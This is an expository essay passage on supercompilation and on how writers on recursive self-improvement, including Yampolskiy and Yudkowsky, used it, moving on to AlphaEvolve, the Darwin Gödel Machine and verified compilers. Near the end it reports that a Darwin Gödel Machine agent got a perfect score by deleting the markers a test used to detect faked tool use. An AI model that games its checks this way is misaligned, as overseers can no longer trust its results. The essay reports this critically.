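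In the first round, Turchin unwinds both loops together, pairing the first A with the first B, and so on. The two loops merge into a main loop that removes an a from the input and adds a c to the output. But the resulting program also builds two strings of b's as counters, which it uses only to check at the end that they are equally long. Two more loops, which can never produce a result, handle histories with too many A's or too many B's. At first sight, this program is worse than the original.

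For the second round, he puts the new program through the same procedure, but works backward from the end of the histories. This shows that the two useless loops can never lead to a valid ending, so they disappear. Another pass over what remains removes both counters, but introduces a new one:

```
start with guess = [] and out = []
at each step, either add 'a' to guess and 'c' to out
              or, if guess = x, return out
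```

On the input aa, the guess starts empty and grows to a, then to aa, and the program can then return cc. The program is nondeterministic because nothing determines which of the two options it takes at each step. If it compares the guess with the input at every step, the total work grows with the square of the input's length.

In the third round, the supercompiler replaces the growing guess with a shrinking input:

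```
F(x) = G([], x)

G(out, 'a' rest) = G(out 'c', rest)
G(out, [])       = out
```

This is the one-pass program Turchin wanted. For a string of n letters it takes n + 2 steps, compared with 2n + 3 for the original.

The method can also produce much larger gains. Turchin considers a program that guesses a string by adding an a or a b at each step. For an input of 20 letters, a machine that tries every string up to that length must try about two million. His method turns the guessing program into one whose running time is proportional to the length of the input.

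Repeated rounds help here because each round gives the supercompiler a different program, consisting of the interpreter and the latest version of the program being optimized. But Turchin carried out all three rounds by hand and made important choices in doing so. He notes that unwinding one loop at a time would have returned the original program. He formulated two principles for making such choices and was confident that a program could follow them, but conceded that only writing that program would prove it. Hamilton points out that the method can achieve greater-than-linear speedups but has no automatic procedure, and that its heuristics may never finish. Much of the method's power also comes from the rules for rearranging histories, which Turchin himself put into the interpreter.

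After each of the three rounds, Turchin converted the result back into an ordinary program, so there was never more than one interpreter between the supercompiler and the program. He left open whether a taller tower, with a second interpreter on top of the first, would add power. The second might help because the first had helped so much, but the first had helped because it was "clever", and applying the same clever interpreter to itself might add nothing. He still thought it possible that program transformers could become more powerful by "just writing out the next formula of metasystem transition", with no new programs. This would be the stairway effect in a computer, with the machine taking every step after the first mechanically.

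*Verification of Programs via Intermediate Interpretation* (2017) uses the interpreter layer for a different purpose, proving safety properties of programs.

### Supercompilers that help other supercompilers

In 2010 Klyuchnikov and Romanenko, in *Towards Higher-Level Supercompilation*, stacked supercompilers in another way: the lower one proves lemmas for the upper one. One of their examples doubles a number x with an accumulator and then tests whether the result is even:

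```
even(double(x, 0))

double(0, y) = y
double(x, y) = double(x − 1, y + 2)    for x greater than 0
```

The expression even(double(n, 0)) always returns "true". But the accumulator keeps growing during driving, so an ordinary supercompiler has to generalize, and its residual program still contains a branch that returns "false". A lemma that even(double(n, 2)) always equals even(double(n, 0)) can prevent this, because the supercompiler can then replace the first expression with the second and loop back to the start. The prototype found two other lemmas with the same effect, and its residual program can only return "true".

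To prove a lemma, the lower supercompiler transforms both expressions. If the two residual programs are identical except for variable names, the expressions are equivalent. The replacement must also never need more function calls than the original, because otherwise looping back could produce a wrong program. In another example, the first lemma the prototype found was true but failed this condition. For n = 0, the original expression needed one call and its replacement needed two, although for n = 1 the original needed six and the replacement five. The prototype rejected the lemma and found a suitable one.

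The prototype searched for lemmas crudely, trying every expression smaller than the current one. It had only two levels, and Klyuchnikov and Romanenko had not worked out how to make the upper supercompiler stop. They suggested allowing only one lemma at each point before generalizing as usual.

Hamilton's hierarchy, in which distillation is level 2, comes closest to testing Turchin's question. One rule defines every level, so nobody has to design the next one, and in this sense mechanical repetition adds power. But the higher levels transform the user's programs, not the optimizer's own code, and in practice they add little beyond distillation. Chen and Parreaux consider even distillation "generally impractical", because comparing whole graphs adds to the computation that supercompilation requires, which is already very large.

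## How writers on self-improving AI use supercompilation

Valentin Turchin connected supercompilation with machine intelligence, which he thought would require a machine to carry out its own metasystem transitions. (Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risks of AI, is a different person.) In 1986, Valentin Turchin made more concrete proposals, including one for expert systems, which are programs that answer questions from a store of knowledge.

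Such a system holds knowledge on several levels. A medical one might contain facts about a patient, rules for reaching a diagnosis, and rules about which diagnostic rules to try first. The simplest design has an interpreter for each level, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the number of levels. Turchin uses specialization to avoid this. The system can be written as E(q, k), where q is a question and k is the knowledge. With k fixed and q left open, the supercompiler produces a program that answers quickly but cannot learn, because the knowledge is now part of its code.

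To restore learning, Turchin adds a short-term memory for new knowledge. Slow general procedures search this memory, working alongside the fast compiled program. During periods he calls "sleep", when nobody is asking questions, the system supercompiles the new knowledge into its long-term memory. He thought this would be a step towards a "computer individual".

A system like this would get faster at using what it has learned. But the knowledge comes from outside, and the supercompiler stays the same from one period of sleep to the next. Given the compile times Bolingbroke measured in Haskell, these periods might also have to be long.

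Turchin's boldest claim in the 1986 paper is that "Supercompilation is creation of algorithms." Suppose a general method A(s, x) works on data x for any type of problem s. Supercompiling A with s fixed, instead of just running it, gives a new algorithm for that type of problem. Turchin's example is solving a + x = b for x. The general method unfolds the definition of addition and narrows down the possible values of x until one fits. Supercompiling this method gave the usual bit-by-bit subtraction of binary numbers, though nobody had told the machine how to subtract. Turchin thought computers had created so few algorithms because good supercompilers did not exist. His example supports a narrower conclusion, since a person still had to supply a general method that finds the answer, however slowly.

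### Goertzel and the Java supercompiler

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", described a Java supercompiler in his *Profile of Valentin Turchin*, dated August 2000. He wrote that it would make programs run 100 times faster and reach the market in 2001. He concluded that it would make the internet "100 times smarter" and speed up the transition to an "Internet supermind". In 2002 he wrote a white paper on the supercompiler with Andrei and Arkady Klimov.

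Supercompilation could make a program 100 times as fast if the program spends nearly all its time in layers of interpretation, but there is no evidence that it could do so for Java programs in general. In Bolingbroke's Haskell tests, it made programs about 1.7 times as fast on average.

It is also doubtful that making a program faster makes it smarter. A chess program with two minutes per move plays better if its code runs faster, because it can look further ahead, but a program that adds up a bill just gives the same total sooner. Speed improves a program's answers only if the program would otherwise have run out of time, and this condition also matters for optimizers that work on themselves.

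Some descriptions of the method define a supercompiler as a compiler that compiles its own code and so becomes remarkably faster. But applying a supercompiler to itself is an optional experiment, and supercompilers existed for 15 years before Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin presented one that could do it. Their summary gives no figure to support the claimed speedup.

### Yampolskiy's 20% and 3%

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses supercompilation as an example of ordinary self-improvement, which soon runs into diminishing returns. He contrasts this with recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better than the last at making the next one. He writes that a supercompiler applied to its own source code will likely become more efficient "perhaps by 20%" the first time and by 3% the second, and that the gains will reach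 zero after a few more rounds.

If each gain is 15% of the one before, as 3% is of 20%, the speedups multiply as follows:

1.20 × 1.03 × 1.0045 × 1.0007 × … ≈ 1.24

The total gain is about 24%, most of it from the first round.

Yampolskiy repeats the figures in a longer version of the paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Both versions cite Turchin's 1986 paper for the method and Francis Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) for the numbers. Heylighen, a cyberneticist who worked with Turchin on the Principia Cybernetica project, was criticizing the philosopher David Chalmers's account of how AI might improve itself to superhuman levels. He argued that intelligence cannot grow in a closed system because it depends on interaction with the outside world. His argument is philosophical, and Yampolskiy names no supercompiler,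 machine or test that produced the figures, so they are best read as an illustration of diminishing returns.

Yampolskiy bases the example on the principle that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region they cannot leave. This is too strong as stated, because money at compound interest has positive feedback and on paper it grows forever. Real systems do run into limits, but we can't tell from the principle how soon.

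For supercompilers, the equation s1(s) = s1 from the previous section is a better argument, and it implies that the second gain is exactly zero. A second gain of 3% is possible only if someone feeds in the already optimized code and the method is not idempotent.

The supercompiler also illustrates a weak point in Chalmers's argument. As Yampolskiy explains, Chalmers reasons by induction that if one AI can build a slightly more capable one, and that one can do the same, then superintelligence follows after enough generations. This assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. The corresponding assumption fails at the first step for an ordinary supercompiler, because the new version is faster but no better at designing a successor.

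### Yudkowsky's self-optimizing compiler

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same argument in *Recursion, Magic* on November 25, 2008. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind, which they called going "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, and he used the compiler as an example of the kind of self-improvement that would not be enough.

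He imagines an optimizing compiler, written in its own language, that recompiles itself repeatedly. The compiler reaches the same fixed point, s1(s) = s1, after one run, so its improvements to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, written later in the debate, compares the self-optimizing compiler to buying a single bond. An investor who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest increases the holding by 4% a year, to about $739,000 after 50 years with continuous compounding. Someone who buys one bond and never reinvests gets the same payment every year. The compiler's speedup is like that payment because it is useful each time but is never put back into further improvement.

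### Optimizers that run out of time

Yudkowsky himself noticed an exception to the fixed-point argument. Suppose the compiler doesn't have time to try every possible optimization, so it stops after an hour with whatever it has found. If it makes itself 20% faster, the new version can do 20% more searching in the next hour and may find an optimization the first version missed. Its output now depends on its speed, so the argument no longer applies.

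Yudkowsky assumed, unrealistically as he admitted, that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. If one hour of searching at the original speed gives a gain of r, and the current version is faster than the original by g, then

next g = r · (1 + g).

With r = 0.2, the total gains over the original are 20%, 24% and 24.8%, approaching 25%, because each extra gain is a fifth of the one before. Yudkowsky uses k, as in a nuclear chain reaction, for the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. Here k is less than 1.

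The limit is close to the 24% from Yampolskiy's figures, but for a different reason. Yampolskiy's gains shrink because little is left to optimize. In Yudkowsky's example, plenty may be left, but a 20% faster compiler doesn't get much further in its search in an hour. At the limit, it searches as much in an hour as the original would in 75 minutes, so repeated self-application achieves only what the programmer could have had by running the original for another 15 minutes.

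In the same formula, the total gain approaches r/(1 − r) if r is less than 1, so r = 0.5 eventually doubles the speed. If r is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit. With r = 1, it grows to 100%, 200%, 300% and so on.

A real search probably won't keep such a steady rate of return. If the first hour gives 20% but each doubling of the search after that adds only 10 percentage points, the total gain levels off at about 23%. But the returns could jump. If the compiler spends most of its time reversing long lists in the naive way, finding the fast algorithm could make it hundreds of times faster and let it search hundreds of times more in the next hour. A distiller can find this algorithm, but ordinary supercompilation cannot because of the linear bound.

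With a time limit, a question of logic therefore becomes one about the returns to further search, which can be answered only with evidence about the particular search. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took this approach to AI as a whole, proposing that each side in the debate write down the curve it assumes for returns on reinvestment and say which curves history has already ruled out.

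The supercompilers described earlier do not normally fall under this exception. Turchin's stack test and homeomorphic embedding stop driving when configurations show a certain pattern, however long it took to reach them, so a faster supercompiler with the same test stops at the same place.

Real compilers can also use information that isn't in the source code. One reader of *Recursion, Magic* pointed to profile-guided optimization in Microsoft's C++ compilers, which collects data from actual runs of a program and uses it to decide what to optimize. A second round can then give a different result because the compiler has new information. The reader described the speedups as worthwhile but modest.

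### Tyler's objection

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that most AIs would not go foom even if they could modify themselves, and again gave the self-optimizing compiler as an example. He thought the danger was an AI that reached a point where its improvements began to set off many more. Tim Tyler, a programmer and writer on machine intelligence, objected in the comments in December 2008 that the compiler was the wrong example.

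Tyler saw no such point. He argued that machines had been improving themselves for decades through tools that restructure code (refactoring) or check it for errors, and that programmers had applied these tools to the tools' own code since the early days of Smalltalk. He preferred refactoring to compilation as an example because refactoring continues as a program changes, whereas nobody can compile an already compiled program very many times. Tyler had worked on refactoring tools and saw only a long series of tiny steps. He titled his essay on the subject *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Elsewhere, he predicted that machines would overtake people gradually, in one domain after another.

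Much of the exchange was about who had thought of what first. Yudkowsky suspected that Tyler had read his compiler argument, forgotten it and reinvented it as an objection. Tyler replied that his own essay was from February and Yudkowsky's post from November, and that he had never mentioned self-optimizing compilers.

Another participant replied, more usefully, that the machines were not writing the code for any of these tiny steps. A refactoring tool, like a compiler, is supposed to preserve what a program does. The process Tyler described can continue past the fixed point because people keep adding new functions to the tool, so its speed depends on them.

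In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much a better tool speeds up such a process. Their example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. Turchin described the same hope in his stairway effect, which also involves tools for improving tools. Hanson observed that Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

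Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. Word processing makes it easier to move text around, but the writer still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% shrinks to 2%. Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind itself should count as "recursive", when every innovation that gives people something new to improve can speed up other improvements.

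Tyler was right that machines had long contributed to their own improvement but, as his critic correctly pointed out, people wrote the improvements. In 2008, their role was a strong reason to expect such progress to stay at a human pace. It is a much weaker reason now that AI systems write code themselves.

### Systems that change what they compute

A program that may change its own function can escape the fixed point without human help, but this does not guarantee continued progress. Yudkowsky's example was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It used rules of thumb, some of which could modify other rules or themselves. It started, for instance, with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too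 few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

Large language models now supply some of that knowledge. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the code used to train Gemini. This made that part of the code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The multiplication still gives the same product, so this particular change is the kind an optimizing compiler might make. But here the savings help train a new model that may propose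 better changes. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and write that each round of feedback takes months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and rewrites the program that does the rewriting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent modifies this code but not the language model. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The later agents solve tasks that the first one could not, so they compute a different function from the first.

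To test whether the agents had also become better at improving agents, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and it did worse. This is evidence that the agents had improved in this way, a step that the self-optimizing compiler lacks, though the experiment ran for a limited number of rounds and used a fixed language model. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They got better results by choosing agents according to their descendants' performance.

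AI laboratories also use their models to develop the next ones. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. This resembles the process Tyler described, in which people and machines improve a system together, except that the machine now does some of the work his critic reserved for people. Such reports show that the feedback exists, but the value of k depends on how much faster the next model arrives and how much it adds in turn.

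### Proofs and tests

A supercompiler with a correct core guarantees that the program it produces is equivalent to the original, and all these systems give up that guarantee. A system that keeps whichever version scores better on its tests is only as reliable as those tests. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect the pretense.

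Work on verified compilers suggests how a program could change itself and keep a guarantee about its behavior. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that their compiler's output behaves as the source program requires. They then ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant, which extended the proof to the compiler's own machine code. Applying the compiler to itself makes it more trustworthy, because nobody has to rely on an unverified compiler to build it.

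A self-improving system needs more than this because its successor should do something new. The system would have to prove that the successor meets a fixed requirement, even though the successor may make further changes based on its own proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot simply certify a successor that reasons by the same rules. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) works around this by assuming stronger mathematical axioms, and develops a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. The technique still requires someone to state precisely what every successor must do, whereas a supercompiler can use the original program as that statement.
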